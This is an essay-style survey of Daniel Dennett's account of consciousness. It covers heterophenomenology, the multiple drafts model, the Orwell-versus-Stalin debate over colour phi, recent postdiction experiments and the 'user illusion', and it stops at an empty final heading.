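# Daniel Dennett's account of consciousness: heterophenomenology and the user illusion

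## What is heterophenomenology, and how does it treat reports of experience?

Phenomenal consciousness is the felt side of experience, what it is like for someone to see red or be in pain. Many philosophers think that experiences have qualia, private qualities that the person having the experience knows directly. The psychologist Max Velmans, in *Heterophenomenology versus Critical Phenomenology*, gives hardness, redness and itchiness as examples. Neuroscientists can hope to explain how people tell red from green, or why they pull a hand away from a flame. The philosopher David Chalmers thinks such explanations leave unanswered why brain processes come with felt experience at all, a question he named the "hard problem".

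Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) was an American philosopher at Tufts University who spent his career arguing that minds are part of the world that ordinary science describes. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991) and later work, he held that consciousness is real but very different from what people think it is, and that nothing has qualia.

Anyone who studies consciousness has to decide what to do with introspection, a person's way of forming beliefs about their own current mental states. The first experimental psychologists relied on it, training subjects to break their experience down into its elements, but their results conflicted. Velmans recounts that Oswald Külpe's laboratory found fewer than 12,000 distinct sensations while Edward Titchener's found more than 44,435, and nobody had a good way to tell who was right. In 1913 the behaviourist John Watson proposed that psychology drop consciousness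 altogether and study behaviour. Dennett wanted to keep subjects' reports and drop only the assumption that they are true. He called this heterophenomenology, the phenomenology of someone other than oneself.

### From sounds to a catalogue of beliefs

Dennett always said that most of heterophenomenology was obvious. As Dennett (2003) describes it in *Who's On First?*, the researcher records the subject's vocal sounds, then interprets them as speech acts: reports, questions, corrections, requests. Button presses can also count as speech acts once the researcher and subject have agreed on what a press means, and they can be timed more exactly. From the speech acts, the researcher works out what the subject believes about his own experience and compiles a catalogue of these beliefs, which Dennett calls the subject's heterophenomenological world. This catalogue, together with whatever the researcher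 can measure in the subject's brain and surroundings, is supposed to be all the data for a theory of consciousness.

Heterophenomenology adds only beliefs to what an ordinary physical scientist already accepts, and Dennett is relaxed about what beliefs are. He compares them to horsepower, which measures something real about an engine but is not a part found inside it.

*Consciousness Explained* (1991) makes a more controversial comparison, between subjects' reports and fiction. Readers of the Sherlock Holmes stories don't ask how Conan Doyle found out the colour of Holmes's easy chair, because whatever he writes is true within the story. Dennett proposed that researchers treat a subject's account of his experience the same way, at least at first, and later look in the brain for processes that resemble what the subject described. If they find them, they can conclude that the subject was talking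 about those processes all along, and if they find little resemblance, that he was sincere but mistaken.

Dennett admits that this is an odd way to treat another person. If someone ran into the laboratory shouting that the building was on fire, the heterophenomenologist would write down that subject S believes the building is on fire, and ask what it is like to think so.

In the 1991 book, Dennett grants the subject "total, dictatorial authority over the account of how it seems to you", but no authority over what is happening inside him. If the subject complains that part of his experience is beyond words, the researcher records that he believes this, and a later theory has to explain either why that part is indescribable or why he wrongly thinks it is.

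The psychologist Anthony Jack asked Dennett what would break the rules of heterophenomenology, complaining that they seemed very permissive. Dennett's answer was "lone-wolf autophenomenology", where the researcher is her own only subject and offers what she finds in herself as evidence. She may try the experiment on herself first, as most experimenters do. But if she becomes convinced that she has discovered some feature of consciousness, scientists must explain that belief like any other, without presupposing that it is true.

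### Why stop at beliefs?

The philosopher Joseph Levine objected in 1994 that the catalogue starts in the wrong place. A theory of consciousness must answer to conscious experiences themselves, he argued, and not merely to what people judge about them. Dennett replied by setting out what a researcher passes through on the way from experience to record:

- (a) the conscious experiences
- (b) the subject's beliefs about them
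- (c) the judgments in which he puts those beliefs into words
- (d) the utterances

The researcher hears the subject's utterances and interprets them to work out what he believes about his experiences. Levine wants her to go further, to the experiences themselves. Dennett thinks she gains nothing by doing so. If the subject has experiences that he does not believe he has, they are as inaccessible to him as to everyone else, so they add no usable data. If he believes he has experiences that he does not have, the researcher needs to explain why he believes in them, since there are no such experiences to explain.

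This is hard to fault as advice about where to begin, but it gives less support to the stronger claim that the catalogue leaves nothing out. Someone may notice the hum of a fan only when it stops, and judge that she had been hearing it for an hour, even though she had no belief about hearing it until then. We can still ask whether she was conscious of the hum, and evidence from her brain or behaviour might one day help to answer that. A finished theory might therefore have to include experiences that a person has no beliefs about, even though they are useless as a starting point.

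Dennett's argument also leaves out the ordinary case, in which someone believes he is in pain and he is. A full explanation of why people believe in the Moon includes the Moon, since it is a large part of the cause. If pain likewise helps to cause the belief that one is in pain, a full explanation of the belief will include the pain, so the experience Levine cares about is not left out. Levine's worry has force only if felt experience has no effects, because one could then explain every belief about experience without mentioning the experience itself. It would be strange, though, if people's experience had no influence on their beliefs about it.

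### Mental rotation, masked words and a robot

In a test case published in 1971, Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of line drawings and asked them to press one button if the two showed the same object from different angles, and another if they showed different objects. Most subjects said they solved the problem by turning one figure in their mind's eye to see whether it matched the other. Shepard and Metzler found that response time rose linearly with the angle between the figures, by about one second for every 60 degrees in practised subjects.

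Everybody in this research accepts that it seems to the subjects as if they are rotating an image. They disagree about whether anything in the brain works like a rotating image. The straight line in the timing data is what one would expect if something does, but Zenon Pylyshyn and others soon proposed explanations of the same timing that didn't involve images. Dennett argues that the experiment would have been a waste of effort if psychologists simply believed their subjects, who had said from the start that they were rotating images.

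Masked priming is the harder case because the open question is about consciousness itself. An experimenter flashes a word on a screen and follows it very quickly with a blank or patterned rectangle, the mask. Subjects sincerely say that they saw no word. Yet when asked to complete the stem "fri", subjects shown "cold" tend to write "frigid", and those shown "scared" tend to write "fright". One hypothesis is that they consciously saw the word and the mask made them forget it at once. The other is that they picked up its meaning without ever being conscious of it.

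The catalogue contains no flashed word, because it seems to the subjects that there was none. It favours neither the hypothesis that they were conscious of the word and then forgot it nor the hypothesis that they were never conscious of it. The subjects can't settle the question by searching their memories, but Dennett thinks later theory might. If they were picking out some feature that people in every other setting can pick out only when conscious of it, that would be a fairly good reason to say that they were conscious of the word and then forgot it. They would then learn from the theory that they had had an experience. Dennett also allows that the question may be ill-posed, as his multiple drafts model of the brain suggests about some cases of this kind.

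In his 1991 book, Dennett's example of a system that might misdescribe its own workings is Shakey, a wheeled robot built at the Stanford Research Institute in the late 1960s. Shakey told boxes from pyramids by computing the edges and corners in its camera signal. Dennett imagines asking a talking version of Shakey how it does this. Depending on how its designers had set up its speech, it might describe searching long strings of zeros and ones, or drawing lines around shapes in its mind's eye, or it might answer that some things just look boxy. Nothing inside Shakey looks at a picture, so the talk of drawing lines would be at best a metaphor, and Shakey might have no way of knowing that. People who report rotating mental images could be in the same position. Dennett later admitted that he had skipped the details of how such a robot would come to speak, and that his argument might have a flaw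 there, though he knew of nobody who had found one.

### Do scientists trust their subjects?

Alvin Goldman (1997), in *Science, Publicity, and Consciousness*, denied that researchers practise any such agnosticism, arguing that they regularly rely on their subjects' introspective reports. The two men continued the argument by email, and Dennett (2001) appended the exchange to a paper on first-person science. Goldman did not think mental rotation counted against him, because researchers who don't ask subjects about the fine structure of their thinking can still trust them on other matters. His best example was blindsight, a condition in which brain damage leaves people unable, by their own account, to see anything in part of the visual field, though they can respond to things there. Goldman argued that people find blindsight interesting because scientists believe the patients who say they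 see nothing.

Dennett answered that the phenomenon would vanish if the patients turned out to be lying or hysterical, so researchers had better not take their word for it. But when Goldman pressed him on whether researchers give the reports some initial credence, he replied "Of course", and added that this was consistent with "a kind of agnosticism". This was a real concession, because Goldman claimed only that scientists trust introspection provisionally, as people trust sight or memory. Goldman's description of laboratory practice seems to be the more accurate one.

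Chalmers made the same complaint. He used Velmans's term "critical phenomenology" for the policy of accepting reports as a guide to experience unless there is a specific reason to doubt them. Dennett challenged both of them to name an experiment that their policy permits and his forbids. Chalmers conceded that there is none, because any result that one side describes as a guide to experience the other can redescribe as data about reports. He said the two sides differ in how they interpret the results. Velmans asked in return for an experiment that critical phenomenology could not accommodate, and Dennett did not produce one.

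Velmans offered pain as a counterexample. Doctors measure it by asking patients to fill in rating scales and questionnaires, and as late as 2005 they had no valid physiological index to use instead. If the painfulness of pain were only a false belief, he asked, how could aspirin remove it? This is a good objection, but it probably doesn't apply to Dennett's view. In the emails that Velmans (2001) published as *A Dialogue with Dan Dennett*, Dennett protests that he has no doubts about the reality of experience and is neutral only about its nature. He says he rejects qualia in the way a doctor rejects evil spirits while treating the tuberculosis that people once blamed on them. He still accepts everything that pain does in the person who has it, which aspirin could certainly change.

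Goldman still disagreed with Dennett about what people are reporting when they say how things seem to them. He held that when a stick in water looks bent, the person is in a visual state and does not merely believe something. He also cited déjà vu, in which people feel that they have lived through a moment before while knowing that they have not. Dennett replied that to feel this way is to notice a strong temptation to judge that it happened before. This reply works fairly well for déjà vu, which has little content besides the temptation, but less obviously for a toothache.

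### Can people be wrong about how things seem?

Goldman thought that Dennett trusted subjects too little, but Eric Schwitzgebel (2006) argued in *No unchallengeable epistemic authority, of any sort, regarding our own conscious experience* that he trusted them too much. Dennett had written that nobody is infallible about their own consciousness, "Period." Schwitzgebel questioned why he would then give anyone dictatorial authority over anything.

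Schwitzgebel's example is someone who says that her visual experience is sharp and detailed all the way out to the edges. Simple tests suggest she is wrong, since people cannot identify even large objects far out in the visual field. Dennett would say that she is right about how it seems to her and wrong about what is going on in her. Schwitzgebel sees no reason to grant that she is right about how it seems to her, because she made a claim about her experience and the claim is false. Comparing her to a novelist makes the problem worse. Doyle cannot be wrong about Holmes's chair, because the chair does not exist. If subjects resemble Doyle, they cannot be wrong about their experience either, yet Dennett's book describes many such mistakes. Schwitzgebel would compare subjects to witnesses in court, who have authority over what their testimony is but not over whether it is true.

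Dennett more or less accepted this. According to *Some Questions on Heterophenomenology* (2009), he endorsed by email a reading of Schwitzgebel's in which "seeming" has two senses. On this reading, people have almost unchallengeable authority over their judgments about their experience, but no special authority over the stream of experience behind those judgments. This clears up the confusion about authority, but if people can misjudge their stream of experience, it is hard to see why Dennett should also deny, as he does in the 1991 book, that there are "real seemings" beyond what people judge.

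### Husserl, and the claim to neutrality

Dennett likened the researcher's suspension of belief to the *epoché*, or bracketing, a technique of Edmund Husserl, who founded the philosophical school of Phenomenology early in the twentieth century. Dennett thought that Husserl went wrong by applying it to himself, and he classed the school with the failed introspectionists. Dan Zahavi (2007), in *Killing the straw man*, replies that this misreads Husserl. In the *epoché*, a philosopher stops taking the world for granted in order to study how trees, symphonies and other people appear to anyone. He does not inspect private items in his own mind, and he expects others to check and correct his analyses.

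Zahavi is persuasive about the history, and Dennett's remark that if his reading was wrong it was "so much the worse for Husserl" (in Zahavi's paraphrase) is hardly a defence. Dennett later gave a better answer, which was that Phenomenologists are already doing heterophenomenology when they join in experiments on other people. In any case, misreading Husserl does not damage the method.

Zahavi also thinks that Dennett had decided against phenomenal consciousness beforehand, and that the mere possibility of error does not justify neutrality. Doctors do not suspend judgment on whether breast cancer exists because mammograms sometimes mislead. The analogy is not quite fair, since a doctor can check a mammogram against a biopsy, but there is no comparable test for qualia. In *The Fantasy of Third-Person Science*, Shannon Vallor (2008) goes further and calls the method incoherent, arguing that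 any science gets its authority from the same evidence of experience that Dennett treats as fiction. That seems too strong. A scientist who reads a dial relies on seeing it, but she does not need a theory of what seeing is, and Dennett claims to leave open only the nature of seeing.

As a set of rules for collecting evidence, heterophenomenology is about as neutral as Dennett says. Masked priming shows this, as does Chalmers's admission that he would run the same experiments. But Dennett also makes the stronger claim that the data set omits no subjective phenomena. He told Velmans that he brackets whether a conscious person differs at all from a zombie, the philosophers' imaginary being that behaves exactly as a person does but feels nothing. The two would say the same things, so they would get the same catalogue. Someone who takes the hard problem seriously thinks this difference is what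 needs explaining, and will not agree that a data set is complete if it comes out the same either way. Dennett puts the burden of proof on such critics and asks them for one phenomenon that his method cannot capture. Because both sides accept the same experiments, critics cannot produce such a phenomenon by experiment, and no number of successful experiments run by Dennett's rules could show that nothing is missing.

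## Is there a single stream of consciousness in the brain?

People usually describe their experience as a stream. On this description, things happen to them one after another, and at any moment a sight or a sound either has entered the stream or has not. Heterophenomenology records this as a belief people have about their experience, and leaves open whether anything in the brain corresponds to it. Dennett's own theory, which he developed with the neurologist Marcel Kinsbourne, is that the brain contains no such single stream.

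### The Cartesian Theater

René Descartes thought that signals from the senses converge on the pineal gland, near the middle of the brain, and there affect an immaterial mind. Hardly any scientists still believe in an immaterial mind, but Dennett and Kinsbourne (1992) argued in *Time and the Observer* that many still assume the signals converge somewhere in the brain. They called this place the Cartesian Theater, where "it all comes together" for an inner observer to judge. A theory that includes such a place has not explained observation, because the inner observer's consciousness also needs explaining.

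Few materialists would admit to believing that there is a finishing line somewhere in the brain, where the order of arrival fixes the order of experience, and some critics called this view a straw man. Dennett and Kinsbourne thought the belief shows up in the questions materialists ask. Someone who asks exactly when a sound became conscious, and whether the brain had identified it by then, is assuming that such a line exists.

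The responses to their paper gave them some support, showing that the idea of a single place in the brain where consciousness happens had real defenders, at least in 1992. Dennett and Kinsbourne (1992), in *Escape from the Cartesian Theater*, replied to a large group of commentators. One of them, the neurologist Antonio Damasio, agreed that the idea "informs virtually all research on mind and brain". The neuroscientist Benjamin Libet objected that no experiment had yet ruled out a single location. The philosopher Ned Block proposed a "Cartesian Module", one system in which all conscious events occur.

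### Many drafts and no final one

Dennett and Kinsbourne called their alternative the multiple drafts model. It makes three claims:

- Once some part of the brain has discriminated a feature, such as the colour of a spot, the brain does not present that feature again to a central observer.
- The times at which the brain makes its discriminations do not fix the order in which things seem to happen.
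- The discriminations add up to something like a narrative, which the brain keeps revising in several places at once, but no version of it is the canonical record of what the person experienced.

Dennett and Kinsbourne argue that experience is not a jumble because the thousands of small judgments made all over the brain affect one another. Each helps to guide action and shapes the judgments that follow, and those that conflict with the rest tend to drop out. This is only a sketch, and they admitted that their original paper had not described the mechanism. They found some evidence against a single point of decision in work by Marc Jeannerod, whose subjects reacted to the same stimulus at different times depending on whether they used a hand or their voice. But Dennett and Kinsbourne pointed out that the difference might only mean that the spoken response was harder to prepare.

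The claim about order depends on a distinction between the time represented and the time of representing. A historian can describe the end of a war in chapter one and its outbreak in chapter five, and no reader will conclude that the war ended before it began. Similarly, the brain could register a later event first and still represent it as later. Dennett and Kinsbourne offer a spatial parallel. When someone looks at a large ring, the visual cortex responds with two half-circles lying back to back, and no other part of the brain has to join them before the person can see a ring. They accept that some tasks do require the brain's representations to occur in the same order as the events.

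### Taps on the arm and spots on a screen

Two experiments show why the distinction matters. In 1972 Frank Geldard and Carl Sherrick placed mechanical tappers at the wrist, near the elbow and on the upper arm. A typical series had five taps at the wrist, two near the elbow and three on the upper arm, spaced 50 to 200 milliseconds apart. Subjects felt the taps travel up the arm at even intervals, as if a small animal were hopping along it, so the effect became known as the "cutaneous rabbit". Even the second tap seemed to land some way above the wrist.

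Geldard and Sherrick used catch trials to test whether the brain had learned to expect taps further up the arm. They delivered the five wrist taps and then stopped. Subjects felt all five at the wrist, so the later taps, when they came, must have changed where the earlier ones seemed to fall.

Paul Kolers and Michael von Grünau found a similar effect in vision in 1976. They flashed a red spot for 150 milliseconds and, 50 milliseconds after it disappeared, flashed a green spot up to 4 degrees away, which is about two thumb-widths at arm's length. Subjects saw a single spot that moved across and changed abruptly from red to green about halfway, an effect called colour phi. The moving spot seemed to turn green before it reached the second position, even though nobody could know that the second spot would be green until it appeared.

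### Orwell or Stalin?

Anyone who believes in a single stream of consciousness can fit colour phi into it in two ways. One is the Orwellian account, named for George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, in which the Ministry of Truth rewrites records of past events. On this account, the subject consciously sees a motionless red spot and then a motionless green one, and his brain immediately replaces the memory with one of a moving spot. He is sincere, but he misremembers what he saw.

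On the Stalinesque account, the brain holds back the red spot until the green one has arrived, makes up the movement between them, and only then lets the edited sequence into consciousness. The name refers to Stalin's show trials, which presented false testimony to an audience. The subject remembers his experience correctly, but the experience misrepresented what appeared on the screen.

Over longer periods, a false memory is easy to tell apart from a false experience. If a man chats with a bearded stranger and a week later remembers him as clean-shaven, his memory is false, and a friend could confirm that the man remarked on the beard at the time. Dennett asks whether the same distinction makes sense within a fifth of a second.

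One might try to decide between the Orwellian and Stalinesque accounts by asking subjects to press a button as soon as they see red. Dennett and Kinsbourne expected them to respond just as fast when a green spot followed as when none did, and too fast for the green spot to have had any influence. Both accounts could explain this result. The Stalinesque account implies that the subject was not yet conscious of red when he started to press, but its defender can say that the instruction had prepared an unconscious reaction and that the conscious sight of red came afterwards. If the subject insists that he saw red before he pressed, the defender can reply that his brain may have edited that order too. The Orwellian takes the quick press as a sign that the subject was conscious of red straight away, but then forgot that the red spot had been standing still.

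The two sides agree on what appeared on the screen, when each part of the brain responded, what the subject did and what he says about it. They disagree only about whether the revision came before or after the start of consciousness. Dennett and Kinsbourne conclude that no fact makes either side right. Dennett wrote in *Consciousness Explained*, as quoted in *Reporting dream experience*, that on this scale the subject's point of view is "spatially and temporally smeared".

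Dennett and Kinsbourne explain colour phi as a judgment the brain makes after the green spot arrives, that a spot had moved and changed colour on the way there. The brain does not have to fill in the missing stages for an inner viewer. Roger Shepard, whose mental rotation experiments Dennett had discussed, objected that the brain sometimes does run through intermediate states. Dennett and Kinsbourne conceded that they had overstated their case, but replied that a signal that something moved is not the same as a series of images showing the movement.

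### Does it follow that there is no fact?

Several commentators, including the philosophers William Lycan and Robert Van Gulick, accused them of verificationism, the doctrine that a question has no answer if no evidence could settle it. Most philosophers reject that doctrine. Nobody will ever find out whether Julius Caesar had an odd or even number of hairs when he died, but presumably he had one or the other.

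Dennett had invited the charge by calling his position "first-person operationalism" in the 1991 book. As *The Logic of Appearance* recounts, this position denies that anyone could be conscious of a stimulus without believing that they were. That is hard to reconcile with his remark about masked priming, that subjects might learn from a later theory that they had been conscious of a word they deny seeing.

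Dennett and Kinsbourne's 1992 reply contains a better argument, which does not depend on what anyone could find out. British and American negotiators signed a peace on 24 December 1814, but British forces fought the Battle of New Orleans in January 1815 because the news had not reached them. Even if historians established the minute at which every official heard of the peace, they could not say exactly when the British Empire learned of it, because the Empire was nothing more than its officials and institutions. Dennett and Kinsbourne think that a person is likewise nothing more than the processes in his nervous system, so there need be no exact moment at which he, as opposed to some part of his brain, becomes conscious of a red spot.

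The analogy answers the simple charge of verificationism, because it explains the missing fact by something other than our ignorance. But the Empire plainly did not know of the peace on 1 December and plainly did by the summer, so only the dates in between are unclear. Dennett and Kinsbourne need colour phi to fall within a similar grey area, which would require the start of consciousness to be blurred over something like a fifth of a second. It may be blurred that much, but the analogy cannot show that it is.

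Another commentator, Clark, similarly argued that scientists might yet discover some property that brain events acquire at a definite time and that makes them conscious. Dennett and Kinsbourne called this "property K" and asked why anyone should treat it as the mark of consciousness. Their own candidate was membership in whatever activity temporarily dominates the cortex, but they saw no principled way to decide how long an event must belong to it. They were right to ask for a reason, but a good theory might provide one. If a sudden shift from one state of brain activity to another explained why people can remember a stimulus, report it and deliberately act on it, scientists would have a fairly good reason to date consciousness from that shift.

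Block instead accused Dennett and Kinsbourne of assuming without argument that phenomenal consciousness does not exist. They replied by asking how he proposed to find out which brain events have it. If he relies on what subjects say, both the Orwellian and the Stalinesque accounts can explain his evidence. If he says that experience goes beyond anyone's judgments, even a subject watching his own brain on a screen could not find out. This makes phenomenal consciousness sound very hard to study, but it does not show that it does not exist. Against Block, the argument does seem to rely on verificationism.

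### Masks that work backwards

In metacontrast, an experimenter flashes a disc and then a ring that closely surrounds the place where the disc was. Subjects often report only the ring. An Orwellian theorist says that they consciously saw the disc and then forgot it, while a Stalinesque theorist says that the ring stopped the disc from ever becoming conscious. Dennett and Kinsbourne think there is no right answer in this case either.

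Some philosophers reply that this description leaves out too much, and that the details favour the Stalinesque account. According to *Roles of contour and surface processing in microgenesis of object perception*, the ring hides the disc most strongly when the two appear about 20 to 80 milliseconds apart, and only weakly when they appear together or more than 150 milliseconds apart. *Need for cross-level iterative re-entry in models of visual processing* puts the strongest effect at about 100 milliseconds in daylight viewing, and describes an influential theory in which the brain's fast response to the ring suppresses its slower response to the disc. If the ring interrupts the processing of the disc, it is natural to think that the disc never reached consciousness. An Orwellian needs to explain why forgetting happens only within the same narrow window.

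This is a modest advantage, because the Orwellian can adopt the same mechanism and say that the ring interrupts the formation of a memory. The delay at which masking is strongest also depends on which feature of the disc subjects have to judge. That would be surprising if the whole disc entered consciousness at one moment, but much less so if the brain settles different features at different times, as the multiple drafts model proposes.

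### Newer experiments

Psychologists now call it postdiction when a later stimulus changes how people perceive an earlier one, and many explain it in a Stalinesque way. *Distinct ventral stream and prefrontal cortex representational dynamics* describes a proposal that perception is discrete, so that in colour phi people perceive nothing until the second spot has appeared and the brain has unconsciously organised the whole event. *Causal inference shapes crossmodal postdiction in multisensory integration* models a rabbit illusion made of flashes and beeps. In the model, the brain waits until the sequence ends to infer whether the flashes and beeps had a common cause, and this inference can add or remove a flash in the middle. Both sides could accept the model's account of when the brain makes this inference, and the model leaves open when the person becomes conscious of anything.

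In *Individual alpha frequency tACS modifies the detection of space–time optical illusion*, 33 people watched a visual version of the rabbit illusion with either 250 or 500 milliseconds between flashes, and the illusion occurred at both intervals. If the brain delays awareness of an early flash until a later one has corrected its position, it must sometimes wait half a second, which is longer than people need to press a button in response to a flash. Such a long delay is harder to believe, and a revised memory seems at least as likely.

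*Sequential neural dynamics underlie unconscious integration and conscious perception of visual stimuli* (Menétrey, Herzog and Pascucci, 2026) is the most direct recent attempt to separate the stages. Eighteen people saw a vertical line followed by pairs of lines progressively further out, all within 271 milliseconds, which looks like two streams of lines moving apart. If the lower half of one line is shifted slightly left or right, every line in that stream seems to have the same shift. Participants named the shift's direction correctly about 70 per cent of the time, wherever in the stream it occurred. When two lines had opposite shifts, participants could not report them separately, and their answers fell to chance.

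A computer program could detect a shifted line in recordings of electrical activity at the scalp, starting about 200 milliseconds after the line appeared, even when an opposite shift cancelled it in what people reported. A different pattern followed at roughly 400 to 600 milliseconds and corresponded to the combined result. Menétrey and colleagues interpret the early activity as unconscious, and the change from one pattern to the other as the transition towards a conscious percept.

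That is a Stalinesque reading, and the measurements do not require it. The early activity is called unconscious because participants could not report the separate shifts. An Orwellian can say that they were conscious of each shift but had forgotten it by the time they answered. Menétrey and colleagues acknowledge that the recordings do not show exactly when conscious perception occurs, and that the later pattern might reflect a decision made after perception.

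Rimsky Robert, Lisi and colleagues (2026), in *Consciously detecting and recognizing a past visual word*, tried to make people conscious of a word after it had disappeared. They flashed a written word for 12 to 48 milliseconds among masking symbols and played a spoken word about a quarter of a second later. When the spoken word was related in meaning, such as "porcupine" after "hedgehog", participants were better at detecting and naming the written word. They were no better at saying whether it was in capitals or where on the screen it had been. When they named the word correctly, they also gave its position correctly 98.5 per cent of the time after an unrelated spoken word, but 85.7 per cent of the time after a related one.

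Rimsky Robert and colleagues conclude that the spoken word brought the meaning of the written word into consciousness after the masks had destroyed its visual details. They took care to rule out that people had glimpsed a few letters and guessed the rest. In further experiments, hearing the word itself before the masks helped people to report capitals, but hearing it afterwards did not. An Orwellian could still say that participants had briefly seen the whole word, that the masks wiped out their memory of its appearance, and that the spoken word revived a fading memory of its meaning.

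The newer experiments make it implausible that consciousness follows each stimulus after a fixed delay, but they do not decide whether there is a single stream. Anyone who defends a single stream now has to let the delay vary a good deal depending on what comes after the stimulus.

### Fame in the brain

Dennett came to think "multiple drafts" was not vivid enough to displace the image of a theatre, and during the 1990s he proposed another metaphor, "fame in the brain". *Are we explaining consciousness yet?* (Dennett, 2001) applied it to the global neuronal workspace theory of the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache. In their theory, many specialised networks process information unconsciously and in parallel. Information becomes conscious when attention amplifies it into activity across the brain, making it available for memory, evaluation and deliberate action.

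Dennett accepted this but, to prevent a misunderstanding, added that nothing further happens to make a person conscious of information once it is available throughout the brain. In his view, being conscious of the information consists in its wide influence and is not a separate effect of that influence. Similarly, being famous consists in such things as being talked about and recognised in the street, and does not cause them.

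He illustrates this with Jim, a first-time novelist. On Tuesday, *Time* magazine has Jim's picture ready for its cover and Oprah Winfrey has booked him for her show. On Wednesday an earthquake destroys San Francisco, and for a month nobody pays attention to anything else, so Jim doesn't become famous despite having everything that normally leads to fame. Dennett thinks it makes no more sense to say that information was conscious for a few milliseconds, with none of the usual effects, than to say that Jim was famous on Tuesday night. Jim may still become famous later for the book he has already written, which is rather similar to what happened with the masked words that a later spoken word rescued.

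The comparison also affects the dispute about colour phi. If consciousness requires lasting influence, then a motionless red spot that left almost no trace was probably not conscious, and the Orwellian account is false. In 1992 Dennett had said that there was no fact of the matter. The Stalinesque account fails too, because it needs a moment when the finished sequence is displayed, and fame has no such moment. It remains uncertain how much influence is enough, since a red spot that makes someone press a button has had some.

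Block still wanted to separate experience from global availability, and allowed that people might have experiences they do not know they are having. Dennett asked what would make such a state an experience. He thought that potential and actual fame were enough to account for every case in the laboratory. They may well be, but this does not prove that influence and consciousness are the same thing, because someone who thinks that influence merely causes consciousness, or always accompanies it, would expect the same results. Dennett prefers identity because the powers that come with wide influence, such as the ability to reflect on something and act on it in an open-ended way, are the ones that consciousness was supposed to provide. If a theory explains all of them, he sees no need to add a further inner quality.

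## In what sense is consciousness a user illusion or a magic trick?

If consciousness is only widespread influence in the brain, Dennett still has to explain why almost everyone thinks it is something more. He compared consciousness to a computer screen, which shows files and folders to people who don't know how the machine works, and to a magic show, which leaves the audience sure they saw something impossible.

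### The desktop and the virtual machine

Alan Kay and his fellow designers at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto coined the phrase "user illusion" while developing some of the first screens with windows and icons. Someone who drags a document into a folder sees a small picture slide across the screen, but there is no folder inside the computer and nothing slides there. The user doesn't need to know this, and she would work more slowly if she had to think about it.

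Dennett also borrowed the idea of a virtual machine, which exists only as a pattern of activity in another machine's hardware. A laptop, for example, can run a program that makes it behave like an old games console. Dennett (1993), in *Précis of Consciousness Explained*, reprints the 1991 book's summary of how this applies to the brain. The hardware consists of many specialist circuits working in parallel, which humans inherited from animals that had to duck, grasp and recognise faces. The conscious mind is a serial machine running on this hardware. It takes one step after another, like a standard von Neumann computer, although no circuit in the brain is built to work that way. Coalitions of specialists form and replace one another, and their succession amounts to a single train of thought. Some of this organisation is innate, and the rest comes from habits that people develop by experimenting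 on themselves or pick up from their culture, mostly through language.

A virtual thing can do a job without having the physical properties that the job seems to require. In *Facing up to the hard question of consciousness*, Dennett (2018) gives the example of the typesetting program TeX, in which Donald Knuth put "virtual glue" between words. The glue stretches and shrinks until each line fits between the margins, but nothing in the computer is sticky. Virtual things have only the properties somebody gives them, so a programmer has to work hard to let any sound through the walls of a virtual hotel room, while builders struggle to keep sound out of real ones. Dennett thinks the brain could similarly contain something that does everything people expect the redness of an experience to do, without containing anything red.

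Dennett gave culture a larger part in *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017). In a passage quoted in *How Far Does the User-Illusion Go?* (Vicente and Jorba, 2018), he writes that culture installs words and other "thinking tools" in human brains, and that these tools give each person a user illusion, a limited and biased view of what the brain is doing. In his account, people mistake this view for a rendering of the world's colours and sounds, and of their own responses, on the world itself or on a private inner screen. The Economist's review of the book, *How humans became intelligent*, explains that people needed an "edited digest" of their own thinking because they had to share some thoughts and withhold others.

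The icons are the colours, sounds, pains and silent sentences that people find when they introspect, and nerve cells carry out the underlying processes. Vicente and Jorba ask what words have to do with pain, since a brain could surely use pain to inform itself that the body is damaged even if it had never learned a language. They admit that they may have misunderstood Dennett here, but the cultural story seems to suit inner speech and reflection much better than it suits pain.

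### Who is the user?

A computer desktop creates an illusion only for someone who looks at it, but Dennett had denied for decades that anyone sits in a Cartesian Theater looking at the brain's display. In *Why and How Does Consciousness Seem the Way it Seems?*, Dennett (2015) suggests that the users are partly other systems in the brain. The circuits for speech may be unable to use a pattern of firing that the circuits for smell can use, so the brain needs something like a common language.

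Dennett finds it more interesting that the users are other people. In his view, what a person can know about his own mind is simple because other people have to be able to understand it too. He compares this with how languages develop. About 3,000 people on Rossel Island in the South Pacific speak Yélî Dnye, which has ninety distinct speech sounds and thousands of verb forms. Adults who marry into the community hardly ever learn it. The linguist Stephen Levinson thinks it grew so complicated because the islanders rarely had to talk to outsiders. Dennett speculates that constant use between strangers has had the opposite effect on the language people use to describe their minds, simplifying it until anyone can follow it. He adds that if someone somehow grew up alone, other people would find that person's inner life harder to understand than Yélî Dnye.

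This is a plausible account of why people describe their minds as they do, but it is less clear how it explains the way blue looks to someone who isn't describing it to anybody. Dennett's 2018 paper gives a more general answer, based on a rule from computer science that anyone who claims a system contains a representation should also say what uses it and how, specifically enough for an engineer to build it. Such a user need not be conscious, so it doesn't need its own inner observer.

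The comparison with a computer does not extend to the screen. Computers turn stored numbers into coloured light because their users have eyes, but Dennett insists that the brain does nothing similar. The eyes and ears convert light and sound into trains of nerve impulses, and if the brain converted these back into colours and sounds, it would have to convert them into impulses again before it could act on them. He imagines showing a film to Stone Age hunters. They would find little coloured pictures on the reel and understand roughly how it worked, but a DVD would baffle them because it has no colours on it. He says that anyone who thinks there must be subjective colours in the brain is making the hunters' mistake.

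Some critics also think that "illusion" is the wrong word. Scientific American's *An Epitaph for Daniel Dennett, Philosopher of Consciousness* objects that an illusion is a false perception, whereas thoughts are merely imperfect representations. Icons are a good guide to most of what a user wants to know, since dragging a file to the bin really does get rid of it. Vicente and Jorba make a similar point about pain and thought. A woman who breaks her leg learns from the pain that her leg is damaged, which is also what the nerve cells represent. If she silently tells herself that she wishes she were flying to Hawaii, she may be wrong about the exact words, but she knows what she is thinking. They conclude that introspection can show people what their brains are representing, and that in these cases there is no illusion.

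Dennett could accept much of this. In *‘Magic, Illusions, and Zombies’*, from a 2018 exchange with the philosopher Galen Strawson, Dennett allows that people have a kind of direct acquaintance with the contents of their experiences, though not with the properties of those experiences. The illusion, he says, is the belief that having an experience acquaints people with qualia. On this reading, the user illusion can be quite reliable about the leg and Hawaii, but it misleads people about what is going on in them when they have the pain or the thought.

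### Hume's strange inversion

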